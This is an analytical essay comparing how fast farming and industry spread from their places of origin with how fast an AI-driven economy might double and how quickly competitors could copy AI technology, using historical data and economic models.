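The Near East did not keep a large lead in population, as it should have if a high lag ratio favoured the place where a technology began. *Positive feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations* uses radiocarbon dates from several continents to place the start of the population boom around 10,000 BC in the Middle East, some 4,000 years later in East Asia and around 5000 BC in South America. Yet by AD 1, western Asia had about 19 million of the world's 226 million people and China had about 60 million, according to estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison.

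East Asia and South America developed farming independently, so the diffusion lag does not strictly apply to them. But they show that a head start of several millennia gave a region little advantage once its land was full. By AD 1, how much good land a region had and how well its crops grew there mattered more than how early its people had started farming.

The descendants of early farmers did much better than the region where farming began, because they could move elsewhere. Archaeologists argued for decades over whether migrants brought farming to Europe or foragers copied the idea. *The day of the farmer* (Khan) describes the archaeologist Peter Bellwood as a champion of the migration view, who believed that the first farming peoples multiplied quickly and largely replaced everyone else. Genetic studies of living Europeans gave widely varying estimates of the Near Eastern farmers' contribution.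 Two put it at about 20 per cent, and a re-analysis of the data behind one of them raised it to between 50 and 65 per cent.

DNA from ancient skeletons has since settled much of this for Europe. LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025), in *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*, report that early-farmer ancestry exceeded 75 per cent across the whole of Neolithic Europe. That is well above the 20 to 50 per cent Hanson gave on Overcoming Bias in 2008. (People from the Eurasian steppe arrived after 3000 BC and diluted both groups, so living Europeans have a different mix.)

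LaPolice and colleagues also asked how often foragers became farmers. They simulated individuals who move, marry, learn from neighbours and die on a map of Europe, and looked for the settings that reproduce both the speed of the frontier and the ancestry of 618 Neolithic Europeans. The best match had almost no marriage between the two groups, and fewer than one farmer in a thousand converted a forager in any year. They could not have inferred this from the speed alone, since the frontier advances at nearly the same pace with a little learning or none. They add that migration does not guarantee replacement, because if farmers on the frontier often married foragers, farming could reach the Atlantic while the farmers' ancestry was diluted along the way.

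The foragers therefore had a chance to catch up, but most did not do so by taking up farming. In the model of Cortell-Nicolau and colleagues, farmers who arrive with a tenth of the foragers' numbers usually outnumber them within 400 years. When the model is fitted to radiocarbon dates from eastern Spain, Denmark and the Japanese island of Kyushu, farmers appear to have begun in all three places at about 14 per cent of the foragers' numbers. Events varied more than these estimates. Migrants from Korea mixed with the foragers of Kyushu, and some communities elsewhere in Japan later went back to hunting and gathering.

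The people whose descendants filled Europe were largely early adopters of farming rather than its inventors. LaPolice and colleagues describe several centres in the Fertile Crescent where genetically distinct groups took up farming independently. Farming then entered Europe through central Anatolia, where local foragers had become farmers themselves. They lived next to the inventors and on the edge of a continent with few people in it. A simple ratio between one leader and one follower leaves out such a group.

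### Britain's doubling time and its followers

Britain led in industry, and its growth was slower than the phrase "Industrial Revolution" suggests. Nicholas Crafts, in *British Economic Growth during the Industrial Revolution* (1985), estimated that output grew by about 0.7 per cent a year between 1760 and 1780, 1.3 per cent between 1780 and 1801, and 2 per cent between 1801 and 1831. At those rates, output would double in about 100, 53 and 35 years. Maddison's figures give doubling times of 34 years for 1820 to 1870 and 37 years for 1870 to 1913.

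Britain at its peak therefore doubled its output about every 35 years. Hanson's doubling time of 15 years for the industrial era describes the world economy of the late twentieth century, when dozens of countries were catching up at once. Applying it to the nineteenth century overstates the lag ratio by more than a factor of two. A thirty-year lead is two doublings at Hanson's rate but was less than one for Britain.

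The start dates of the followers are more debatable. W. W. Rostow, in *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1960), gave each country a "take-off", a period of two or three decades in which investment rises sharply and growth becomes normal. He dated its start to 1783 in Britain, 1830 in France, 1833 in Belgium, 1843 in the United States, 1850 in Germany and 1878 in Japan. Many economic historians have since given up the idea of a sudden take-off, partly because of the gradual acceleration Crafts found. But Rostow dated all six countries by the same rule, so his dates are useful for measuring lags.

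In the table, the lag ratio is the lag divided by 35 years. The predicted lead factor excludes the growth that would have happened anyway at Britain's pre-1780 doubling time of 100 years. France's exponent, for example, is 47/35 − 47/100 = 0.87, and 2^0.87 is 1.8. The last two columns show how far Britain's output actually rose relative to each country's after 1700, based on Maddison's estimates.

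| Follower | Lag behind Britain | Lag ratio | Predicted lead factor | Britain's actual gain, 1700 to 1870 | Britain's actual gain, 1700 to 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 47 years | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Belgium | 50 years | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| United States | 60 years | 1.7 | 2.2 | less than 0.1 | less than 0.1 |
| Germany | 67 years | 1.9 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Japan | 95 years | 2.7 | 3.4 | 5.7 | 4.5 |

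The prediction is about the right size for Britain's neighbours. With a doubling time of 15 years, Britain's predicted lead would have been a factor of nearly 9 over France and about 80 over Japan, even before any correction for old growth. The actual leads were far smaller.

France, though, had the shortest lag and still lost more ground than Belgium or Germany. Most of that loss came from slower population growth. Britain's population almost quadrupled between 1700 and 1870, while France's less than doubled. Britain's gain on France in output per head over the same period was only about a quarter. By 1913 Germany had nearly wiped out Britain's gain on it, and its total output was slightly larger than Britain's.

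The United States does not fit the model. Its output was a tiny fraction of Britain's in 1700, about equal in 1870 and more than twice as large in 1913. Americans were settling a continent while they industrialised, and millions of Europeans joined them. A country with that much unused land could start two generations late and still overtake the leader. Similarly, in farming, people with land to expand into had done better than the people who started first.

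From the farming transition to the industrial one, the leader's doubling time fell from about 900 years to 35, a factor of 26, while the lag fell from about 3,000 years to between 47 and 95, a factor of 32 to 64. The lag shrank at least as much as the doubling time, so these two cases don't support the premise that the lag ratio rises with each faster growth mode. They are closer to Hanson's guess that a first mover's advantage lasts a fixed fraction of a doubling. But the result depends on which followers are counted, and these five are among the most successful late starters. Countries that have still not fully industrialised are more than 200 years behind. With a doubling time of 35 years, their lag ratio is 6 or more, well above the 3.3 for farming.

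### Britain's share of world output

Maddison's figures do contain the eightfold rise in Britain's share that Forethought cites, but it took 370 years.

| Year | United Kingdom | Western Europe, including the UK | United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 1.1% | 17.8% | 0.5% |
| 1700 | 2.9% | 21.9% | 0.1% |
| 1820 | 5.2% | 23.0% | 1.9% |
| 1870 | 9.0% | 33.0% | 10.0% |
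| 1913 | 8.2% | 33.0% | 21.3% |
| 1973 | 4.2% | 25.6% | 25.3% |

Britain's share rose from 1.1 per cent in 1500 to 9 per cent in 1870. Much of that growth came before Britain had factories. The share roughly tripled between 1700 and 1870, and if it had reached about 4 per cent by 1760, it little more than doubled during the Industrial Revolution.

The difference matters for Forethought's estimate of how far the American share could rise. The ratio of Britain's output to everyone else's rose by a factor of 3.3 between 1700 and 1870. The same increase would take a country from 25 per cent of world output to 52 per cent, while a factor of eight would take it to 73 per cent. Forethought considers a majority the point from which a country could go on to outgrow the rest. A country with 52 per cent only just has a majority, and would not have one if its starting share were a few points lower.

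These are shares of output produced inside the United Kingdom, which then included all of Ireland. They exclude British-ruled India, which produced about 12 per cent of the world's output in 1870. A measure of British power in that year would have to include India's output in some form, but including it would be of little use for studying growth, because India's share had been falling for more than a century.

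Maddison's early figures are also weak because he had few direct records of output before 1820 and often worked from population and rough guesses about income per head. The British share in 1700 could easily be half a percentage point higher or lower, which would put the increase by 1870 anywhere between 2.6-fold and 3.8-fold.

### Britain or Western Europe

Hanson argues on Overcoming Bias that Western Europe gained more relative to outsiders than Britain did relative to its neighbours. Maddison's figures support this at some dates but not at others.

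In 1700 Britain produced 15 per cent as much as the rest of Western Europe. By 1870 it produced 37 per cent as much, 2.5 times the earlier ratio. Over the same period, Western Europe's output rose 2.1-fold relative to that of the world outside Western Europe and the four settler countries in the table. So in 1870 Hanson's claim would have looked wrong, because Britain had gained at least as much on its neighbours as Western Europe had gained on outsiders.

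By 1973, a century later, Britain produced only 20 per cent as much as the rest of Western Europe, and this ratio had fallen back to 1.3 times its 1700 level. Western Europe and the settler countries together went from producing 28 per cent as much as everyone else in 1700 to slightly more than everyone else in 1973, a gain of 3.7 times. Britain's lead over its neighbours lasted about a century, while the larger group's lead over outsiders was bigger and lasted longer.

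### Mali and the countries that caught up

The gap between Britain and Mali shows how long the lead over outsiders could last. Britain's output per head was about 5 times Mali's around 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's now. The 1800 ratio is rough, and anything from 4 to 6 is plausible, because there are no direct estimates for Mali before 1950 and the ratio rests on guesses about West Africa as a whole. Today's ratio is also rough. It adjusts for lower prices in Mali, and at market exchange rates it is nearer 45 or 50.

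The gap has widened fivefold, but it would have widened more if Mali had gained nothing from industry. British output per head has risen more than tenfold since 1800. If Mali's had stood still, British output per head would now be at least 50 times Mali's. Mali's has perhaps doubled or tripled, which means the country has used some industrial technology, but never enough to follow Britain's path. Using the lead factor means assuming that every follower eventually does.

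Countries that started late have usually grown faster than Britain ever did. In *A Unified Theory of the Evolution of International Income Levels* (2005), Stephen Parente and Edward Prescott measured how long countries took to raise output per head from $2,000 to $4,000 in 1990 prices. The median was about 45 years for countries that reached $2,000 before 1950 and about 15 years for those that reached it later. Britain took around 50 years, from about 1840 to 1890, and South Korea took about ten, mostly in the 1970s.

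With a fixed lag, a follower would take as long as the leader did for each doubling. The late starters doubled three times as fast, which fits proportional catch-up better. Parente and Prescott give much the same explanation. The stock of useful knowledge keeps growing, so the later a country removes its obstacles to using it, the more it has to draw on. They blame policy for most of the obstacles, especially rules that protect existing producers and workers from new methods.

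This comparison is biased because it includes only countries that reached $2,000. Mali had not done so by 2008, the last year of Maddison's series. The comparison therefore shows how fast countries catch up once they begin, but not how long they wait to begin, which has been the larger part of Mali's problem.

### Britain's bans on exporting skills and machines

Britain tried to protect its lead by law. In 1719 Parliament made it a crime to recruit British craftsmen for work abroad. A craftsman who did not come home within six months of an official warning could lose his property and nationality. From 1750 a series of laws banned the export of tools and machines for making textiles, and in the 1780s Parliament extended the ban to many tools for working iron and steel. The ban on craftsmen leaving lasted until 1824. The government began to license some machinery exports in 1825 and ended the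 export ban in 1843.

The laws did not stop the machines from appearing abroad. Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered cotton mill at Cromford in Derbyshire in 1771, and by 1784 Johann Gottfried Brügelmann was running a copy near Düsseldorf. Samuel Slater, who had apprenticed in a Derbyshire mill, left for America in 1789 without telling anyone his trade and rebuilt the machines from memory in Rhode Island the next year. William Cockerill, a mechanic from Lancashire, was making wool-spinning machines in what is now Belgium by 1799, and his son John later built one of the largest ironworks and machine shops in Europe. In the 1810s the Boston merchant Francis Cabot Lowell toured British mills, memorised what he could of the power loom and had one built in Massachusetts.

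Mechanics who left Britain could carry their knowledge of machines such as the spinning frame past customs officers. David Landes, in *The Unbound Prometheus* (1969), cites an estimate of about 2,000 skilled British workers on the Continent by 1825, a year after it became legal for them to go. Other technology was exported legally. By the end of the 1770s, the firm Boulton and Watt was selling James Watt's steam engines to French customers.

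British business was also divided over the bans. Engineering firms wanted the foreign orders, while many cotton manufacturers wanted to keep British machines from their foreign competitors. The engineering firms eventually won, after decades in which the law had cost them sales without keeping their designs secret.

The copies came quickly for the time. Thirteen years passed between the two Cromfords, and nineteen between Arkwright's mill and Slater's machines. British output was doubling every 53 years, so these delays were a quarter to a third of the doubling time. Yet by Rostow's dates, Germany and the United States took off more than half a century after Britain. Most of the diffusion lag came after the first machine arrived, while countries found the coal, capital, customers and trained workers to build hundreds more.

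The bans may still have lengthened the lag. A single smuggled machine was worth much less than a regular supply with spare parts and someone to repair it, and the machinery laws made such a supply difficult to get until 1843. Nobody can say how much the bans added to the lag, because war between Britain and France also cut off trade for most of the years from 1793 to 1815. France and Belgium began their take-offs in the 1830s, while the ban on machinery was still in force, so it cannot have been decisive for them.

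### The two transitions compared

The farming column covers the spread from the Near East to north-west Europe, and the industry column covers the five followers that Rostow dated.

| | Farming | How uncertain | Industry | How uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion lag | About 3,000 years | 4,000 to 5,500 years for Britain; long pauses on the way | 47 to 95 years | 13 to 19 years to the first copied cotton machinery in Germany and the United States; over 200 years and counting for Mali |
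| Leader's doubling time | 900 years on average | 1,700 years from radiocarbon dates; 20 to 70 years while new land was filling up | 35 years | 53 years in 1780 to 1801; Hanson's 15 years fits the twentieth-century world, not Britain |
| Lag ratio | 3.3 | 1.7 to 6 on long-run averages; 43 to 152 during the first burst | 1.3 to 2.7 | 0.9 to 1.8 with the slower early growth; 3 to 6 with Hanson's 15 years |
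| Predicted lead factor | About 10 | No more than about 20 in the burst, because the land filled up; the figure of 20 is an assumption | 1.8 to 3.4 | 2.5 to 6.6 if old growth is ignored |
| What the place of origin gained | No lasting lead; under a tenth of world population by AD 1 | Population figures for AD 1 are rough | Output rose 1.6 to 5.7 times relative to four followers by 1870, and fell behind that of the United States | Maddison's figures before 1820 rest on sparse records |
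| Who gained most | Descendants of Anatolian farmers, with over 75% of ancestry in Neolithic Europe | Well supported for Europe; mixing varied elsewhere, as in Kyushu | Britain until about 1870, then Western Europe and its settler countries together | Depends on the date and on whether the measure is output, income per head or descendants |

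## How fast an AI economy might double, and whether technology would spread faster too

For farming and industry, we can estimate both the diffusion lag and the doubling time from historical records, though these may be poor. There are no records of an AI economy, so both estimates have to come from models and analogies. Estimates of its doubling time range from a few weeks to about 30 years, mostly because of disagreement over how much human work machines will take over and how much output people will reinvest.

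### Growth of a few per cent a year

The richest economies now grow by about 2 per cent a year, which doubles their output in 35 years. Most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points at best, and three extra points would cut the doubling time to 14 years. The Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu expects far less, with AI raising American output by about 1 per cent over a decade. Binder (2026) objects in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that Acemoglu's estimate more or less holds AI at its 2023 abilities.

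Jones and Tonetti, at Stanford, assume that machines improve rapidly and still find that growth accelerates slowly. In their model, automation makes output 4 per cent higher in 2040 than it would otherwise be, and 19 per cent higher in 2060. Spread over 35 years, the 2060 gain is about half a percentage point of extra growth a year, which would shorten the doubling time from 35 years to about 28. They call the paper very preliminary and say its weakest part is their use of ChatGPT to estimate how fast tasks become automated.

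The pace is slow because of weak links, tasks whose slowness holds back everything else. If a job consists of ten equally long steps and machines make nine of them instantaneous, the job takes a tenth of the time, and speeding up those nine steps can't shorten it any further. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still decide which matrix to invert. He thinks the large gains will come only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

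Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, accepts that some tasks may resist automation. If people must still do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen can move to it, so production can grow twentyfold before labour runs short. That would limit the lead factor to 20, but Binder expects machines to take over the remaining tasks before production reaches that limit.

Physical work could be the largest weak link. In a toy model in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), computing power grows by about 22 per cent a year, and machines take over a thinking task after 11.5 years and a physical one after 92. The eighty-year delay between them comes from assuming that the physical task needs ten million times as much computing. If computing power doubled every year instead, the delay would be about 23 years. Binder thinks there is no such gap between the tasks, since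 an AI that could do every remote job would already have the spatial reasoning and real-time control that a robot needs.

The two camps also measure different things. Economists forecast GDP, which values goods at their prices, while Binder counts physical output such as steel, machines and electricity. When machines make manufactured goods very cheap, those goods shrink as a share of spending, so GDP can grow much more slowly than the number of factories. Physical output is the better measure of military strength, while GDP better reflects the change people would notice in their incomes.

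### Full automation at 18 per cent

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model an economy in which machines can do all human work. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost.) Growth settles at about 18 per cent a year, which doubles output in about four years. Latham-Proença uses their figure as his benchmark and sets out where it comes from:

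g = (A − δ − ρ) ÷ η

A is the yearly output of one unit of machinery, and δ is the share of machinery that wears out each year. ρ is how strongly households prefer consumption now to later, and η is how much they dislike a sharp rise in consumption from one year to the next. With A = 0.5, δ = 0.1, ρ = 0.04 and η = 2, the result is 0.18.

If nobody consumed anything, the stock of machines would grow at A − δ, or 40 per cent a year, and double in under two years. The doubling time is four years because households in the model consume 44 per cent of output. A country in an arms race might consume much less and grow much faster with the same machines. Nobody has measured A for an economy of robots, mines and data centres, and Latham-Proença says he does not regard 18 per cent as an empirical estimate.

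He also calculates growth if automation stops partway. If machines take over three-quarters of the tasks people do now, growth ends up at 12.1 per cent and output doubles in 5.7 years. If they take over half, growth is 7.7 per cent and output doubles in nine years. RAND, an American policy research institute, gets a result of similar size by comparing two scenarios. In its comparison, an economy where AI replaces human workers is three times as large by 2045 as one where AI only assists them, which works out to an extra 5.5 percentage points of growth a year over twenty years.

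Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review this literature and find that fully automating production dramatically raises growth across a range of models, even if research is not automated. Their result assumes full automation, and much of their disagreement with forecasters who expect growth of a few per cent is over whether it will happen.

### Machines that build machines

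Binder replaces the single number A with the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which list how much electricity, ore and machinery each of about 400 industries needs from the others to produce its output. He adds the robots and computers that would replace each industry's workers. He then uses a method from the mathematician John von Neumann to compute the fastest rate at which all the industries could expand together if nobody consumed any of the output.

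With factories running as they do today, the economy could double every 15 months. If they ran around the clock, it could double in ten or eleven months. In his article, Binder rounds this to a year and puts the doubling time at 20 months if half of output goes to consumption. His full calculations are in a series that begins with *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, and they assume no new technology apart from the AI itself.

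The cost of robots hardly slows growth because it is small compared with the value of their work. A robot that runs day and night and replaces workers paid $30 an hour produces about $260,000 of value a year, so a $30,000 robot pays for itself in six weeks. Binder writes that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not change the growth rate much. This understates the effect, since in the longer version of his article the doubling time rises from 15 months to just over two years when factories keep their present hours.

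A fourfold expansion of the country's machines and buildings would also largely exhaust the reserves of cheap oil. An economy that ran on solar power and batteries, or on nuclear power, would take closer to two years to double at today's costs. Metals would limit growth less, since worse ores would lower the yearly rate by about two percentage points. One reader of the series suspected that advanced chips would be the tightest bottleneck. Binder replied that chips are too small a part of the machinery to hold growth back for long, though he admitted that his tables might not show the problem because they group chips into a larger industry.

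### A slow first doubling

These doubling times describe an economy already made up mostly of mines, machine shops and power stations. Today's economy makes mostly consumer goods and services, and it would have to change before it could grow that fast. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models the change in two ways. The simpler version has investors put a fraction f of present output Y into an automated sector every year, while that sector reinvests everything it makes and grows at rate r. Its capital after t years is

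K(t) = (f·Y ÷ r) × (e^(r·t) − 1)

Total output doubles in about five years if investors put in 13 per cent of GDP, and in about twelve if they put in only 0.1 per cent. The difference is this small because the sector soon finances itself.

The more detailed version follows 71 industries and measures the size of the whole economy by its energy output. The table shows how many years energy output takes to reach each multiple of its present level if consumption stays constant and new factories start work at once.

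| | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories keep present hours | 4.3 years | 6.2 years | 7.7 years |
| Factories run around the clock | 2.4 years | 3.8 years | 4.9 years |

Construction delays and ordinary saving lengthen the first doubling to four or five years in Binder's most plausible cases.

A head start therefore gives a smaller advantage early in such a boom. Binder writes that two years' lead in a doubling economy means four times the production, which is true once the economy doubles yearly. Under the round-the-clock figures, a leader two years ahead produces roughly 1.8 times as much as the follower after 2.4 years and 3.1 times as much after 4.9 years, and approaches four times as much only later. A follower that shortens its lag in the first few years can still avoid most of the gap.

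### What robot factories have managed so far

Robot production gives some evidence of how fast the machines could multiply. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, collected production figures for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. About 16,000 humanoid robots were made in 2025, and output was doubling every six months. Output of four-legged robots was 81,000 and doubling every ten months. Output of robotic arms, an older product already common in factories, was 570,000 and took eight years to double.

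The figure for humanoid robots is the least reliable, since most buyers want them for research or publicity and sales began from almost nothing. To see what urgent demand could do, Denain and Rivière looked at wartime production. American output of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it, when it doubled every eight months. With comparable shocks, robotic arms, drones and wheeled robots would double every 10 to 16 months.

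New factories take six to nine months to build in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries. The supply of precision gears now limits output of humanoid robots to about half a million a year. Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, the world could be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and perhaps 5 to 10 million. Their estimate leaves out robots that help build other robots, which would matter more as the number of robots grew.

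Even very rapid growth would start from a small base. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) calculates that the number of humanoid robots would have to grow by 73.5 per cent a year to match the number of humans by 2050, doubling every 15 months for 25 years.

### The case for months or weeks

Binder's estimate of the doubling time falls to between four and eight months in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, where he lets builders choose cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and use more labour where robots have made it cheap. He also lets them use the cheapest mix of inputs for each product from any American input-output table since 1947. All of these methods have already existed, so better technology could shorten the time further.

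*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses robots' potential earnings to estimate that their number could double in months. If robots pay for themselves within months and their owners spend the income on more robots, the number of robots doubles in about the time one takes to pay for itself. Outside investment could speed this up further until the market is saturated. The paper also notes that duckweed, a floating plant, can double its mass in less than 48 hours and that one species of bacterium doubles in under ten minutes, which shows that fast self-replication is physically possible.

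Duckweed is a weaker guide to industry. It grows in water that already contains its nutrients, and it stops when it has covered the pond. A robot that could copy itself in a day would still be limited by the supply of steel and electricity. In Binder's transition, machinery output doubles within months but electricity output takes years to double, so the slowest essential industry limits how fast the whole economy grows. Doubling times of weeks require new ways of producing energy and materials as well as better robots.

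| Source | What it assumes | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti | Slowly improving human labour limits output | About 28 years |
| Latham-Proença | Machines take over half of human tasks | 9 years |
| Korinek and Suh | Full automation; 44% of output consumed | About 4 years |
| Binder | Full automation with 2017 methods; half of output consumed | 20 months |
| Binder | The same methods; all output reinvested | About 1 year |
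| *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* | Existing methods, chosen for speed | 4 to 8 months |
| Hanson | The next speed-up resembles earlier ones | Weeks to months |

### Three ways the lag could respond

Suppose a follower is four months behind a leader whose output doubles every twelve months. The lag ratio is a third, and the lead factor is 2^(1/3), or about 1.26. Now suppose the leader's output comes to double every three months, and then every month.

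If the lag stays at four months as the doubling time falls from 12 months to three and then to one, the lead factor rises from 1.26 to 2.5 and then to 16. If the lag stays at a third of the doubling time, the lead factor stays at 1.26. The lag might also shrink only in part. If two of the original four months are fixed, such as time spent waiting for a building permit, and the other two shrink in proportion to the doubling time T, the lag in months is 2 + T/6.

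| Leader's doubling time | Lead factor, lag fixed at 4 months | Lead factor, lag shrinks in step | Lead factor, half the lag is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 3 months | 2.5 | 1.26 | 1.8 |
| 1 month | 16 | 1.26 | 4.5 |

A country that starts with a quarter of world output and doubles monthly would end up with about 84 per cent of it in the fixed case, 60 per cent in the mixed case and 30 per cent if the lag shrinks in step with the doubling time. In the mixed case, the two months of lag that cannot shrink multiply the country's lead by 4, and everything else multiplies it by 1.12. The faster the leader grows, the more its final share depends on the part of the lag that cannot shrink, even if that part was small to begin with.

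### Kokotajlo's 2019 argument and his review of it

Kokotajlo's 2019 post is an early argument that the diffusion lag would hardly shrink. He estimated a chance of at least 30 per cent that a gradual AI transition would give one project or one AI a decisive strategic advantage. He used military examples to argue that a thirty-year lead was enough to win in the industrial era. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and a fighter plane could defeat planes from thirty years earlier until it ran out of ammunition.

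He argued that leaks would not speed up much, noting that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its bomb. He also did not expect much more pressure to sell discoveries for quick profit, since investors already supported AI companies that lost money for years.

One reader replied that if AI were driving growth that fast, AI research would absorb a large part of world output, and no company could pay for it without selling something. But the reader noted that a company can sell the use of a technology without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. Christiano's objection was harder to answer. He argued that a project that keeps its discoveries secret still needs energy, machinery and other firms' private knowledge, and a rival that trades for these things will advance much faster. Kokotajlo suggested that a government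 could avoid this problem by taxing the whole economy to fund a secret project.

In his later review, Kokotajlo conceded that a lead measured in time shrinks when everyone's research speeds up. A reader asked whether research might speed up more than the social channels through which secrets leak. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but was unsure whether it would outweigh the shrinkage. He would say only that a decisive lead was probably more likely in an AI transition than in earlier ones.

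### Who does the copying

In 2025, in the comments under Forethought's essay on whether one country could outgrow the world, Kokotajlo again argued that leaking, spying and copying happen at a human pace. Even if China's technology advanced 100 times faster than normal, he wrote, American engineers would still need about as long as they do now to reverse-engineer a Chinese product. He added that spying would get harder, because AIs inside a data centre would replace the people who know the secrets.

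Tom Davidson, who wrote the essay, answered that an economy growing 100 times faster would also ship goods and adopt products 100 times faster, which would help technology spread. He saw no reason why designing something new should speed up more than copying it, since a copier starts with a finished example. He also doubted that spies matter much, and thought public information probably matters more. For example, he thought OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model had made similar systems much easier for others to build.

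Davidson had assumed that the follower countries had AI about as good as the leader's, while Kokotajlo had assumed that they had only human engineers. Kokotajlo agreed that if Germany, France and Brazil had such AIs, technology might spread almost 100 times as fast. So the lag shrinks almost in proportion to the doubling time when AIs of similar quality do the copying, but it barely changes if the work is left to people.

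A follower could also have AI that is good but six months old. Kokotajlo drew on AI 2027, a scenario he helped write, in which the leader eventually does research about 100 times faster than a project six months behind. Davidson roughly estimated that a six-month lead during a burst of AI-driven software progress might equal having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much more cleverly. He accepted that Germany, using Chinese AI, might then be unable to copy American products in time.

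But the burst would eventually have to end, and Davidson expected followers to have nearly equal AI soon afterwards. If factories and power stations then took many years to multiply, followers would have time to catch up. Kokotajlo thought the software and industrial booms would overlap, so the leader might already own more than half of the world's useful machinery when followers' AI caught up. Davidson agreed this could happen if the leader's machinery doubled in under three months, but he was less confident than Kokotajlo that it would.

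Their disagreement about the lag therefore depends partly on the doubling time. A six-month delay produces a lead factor of 1.09 if the first doubling takes four years, as in Binder's transition, and 64 if the economy doubles every month. Davidson has since moved somewhat towards Kokotajlo on the speed of robot production, but he would still bet against a single company outgrowing the world.

### Two centuries of shortening delays

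*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) traced the spread of 15 technologies across 166 countries from 1820 to 2003. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and the lag was shorter for newer technologies.

Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, used 25 technologies and 139 countries and separated two causes of low use. One is a long arrival lag, the delay until people in a country first use a technology, which moves the whole adoption curve to the right. The other is low depth of use, meaning how widely a country uses the technology once it has arrived, which moves the curve down. Latham-Proença reproduces these arrival lags, counted from the date of invention:

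| Technology | Average lag | Lag of quick adopters (10th percentile) | Lag of slow adopters (90th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 25 technologies | 42 years | 8 years | 82 years |
| Personal computers | 14 years | 11 years | 17 years |
| Mobile phones | 14 years | 11 years | 19 years |
| Internet | 6 years | 3 years | 9 years |

Rich countries have arrival lags too, so the lag behind the leaders is closer to the difference between quick and slow adopters. That difference was about six years for personal computers and the internet and eight for mobile phones. Lags appear to have shortened partly because we cannot yet observe an eighty-year lag for a technology only a few decades old.

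These figures are evidence that the lag can change, but not that faster growth shortens it. Output per head in the United States grew at roughly 2 per cent a year throughout the twentieth century, and arrival lags shortened anyway. Telephones, cheap shipping and the nature of the newer technologies are more likely causes. No leading economy has doubled in a year or two, so nobody has observed how lags behave at that speed.

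Arrival lags in poor and rich countries converged over the two centuries, but gaps in depth of use widened. Non-Western countries on average use a technology 47 per cent as intensively as Western ones, and countries at the 90th percentile use it about eight times as intensively as those at the 10th. Comin and Mestieri attribute most of the divergence in incomes since the mid-1800s to depth of use.

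If the digital era's delay of six to eight years stayed fixed while the leader's economy doubled every year, the lead factor would be between 64 and 256. If the delay instead shrank in proportion to the doubling time, which is now 35 years, the lead factor would be only 1.13 to 1.17. In either case, some countries would still use the technology less than the leader. A country that uses a technology 47 per cent as much as the leader is behind by a factor of about 2.1 in its use, even if the technology arrives there immediately.

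## How quickly AI software reaches competitors

AI software can reach a new country without the manufacturing delay that personal computers and mobile phones had. Anyone with enough computers can run a trained AI model once they have its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the blogger scaling01 (2026) in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which a gigabit connection can download in a little over six hours.

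Only someone who has an AI model's weights can copy them in an afternoon, and the companies with the best models mostly keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Competitors have to get the same abilities in other ways, which take anything from a day to more than a year. Some people think fast, cheap copying means an AI growth mode cannot stay local. If competitors could copy the weights in an afternoon for almost nothing, the diffusion lag would be close to zero, and the lead factor would be close to 1 however fast the leader's output doubled. One reader made a similar point on Overcoming Bias in 2008, calling AI an idea that could spread rapidly.

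### Ways out of the leading firm

A rival can start work on a published idea the day the paper appears, but it still has to train a model that uses the idea. For a large model, the experiments, training and testing usually take months.

Rivals can try to rediscover a method that the leader hasn't published, and it helps them to know that one exists. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers, without explaining how it had trained it. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which compares models on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, calls R1 the first really capable open reasoning model, though it had not fully caught up. GPT-4's lead lasted longer, and Meta needed more than a year to match it with Llama 3 405B. DeepSeek already had a strong model that it could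 add reasoning to, whereas matching GPT-4 probably meant training a much larger model than most rivals had tried.

Engineers who change jobs take their knowledge with them, including knowledge of failed experiments, which companies rarely publish. California doesn't enforce agreements that bar staff from joining a competitor, so know-how can move between companies there within weeks. It can take longer elsewhere. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind was paying some departing staff in Britain to stay out of the industry for up to a year.

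Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone can then download and run these open-weight models. This matters most to countries with no AI laboratories of their own. Such a country's lag is the time an open-weight model takes to match the best closed model, whose weights are private. The country may not need a data centre either. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of dated findings, reports that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the best models within a year.

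Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It can begin as soon as a company sells access to a new model, but the copy learns only from that model's answers and usually ends up weaker. scaling01 points out that distillation in the strict sense needs access to the model itself. People also use the word for looser practices, such as having a stronger model grade a weaker one's answers.

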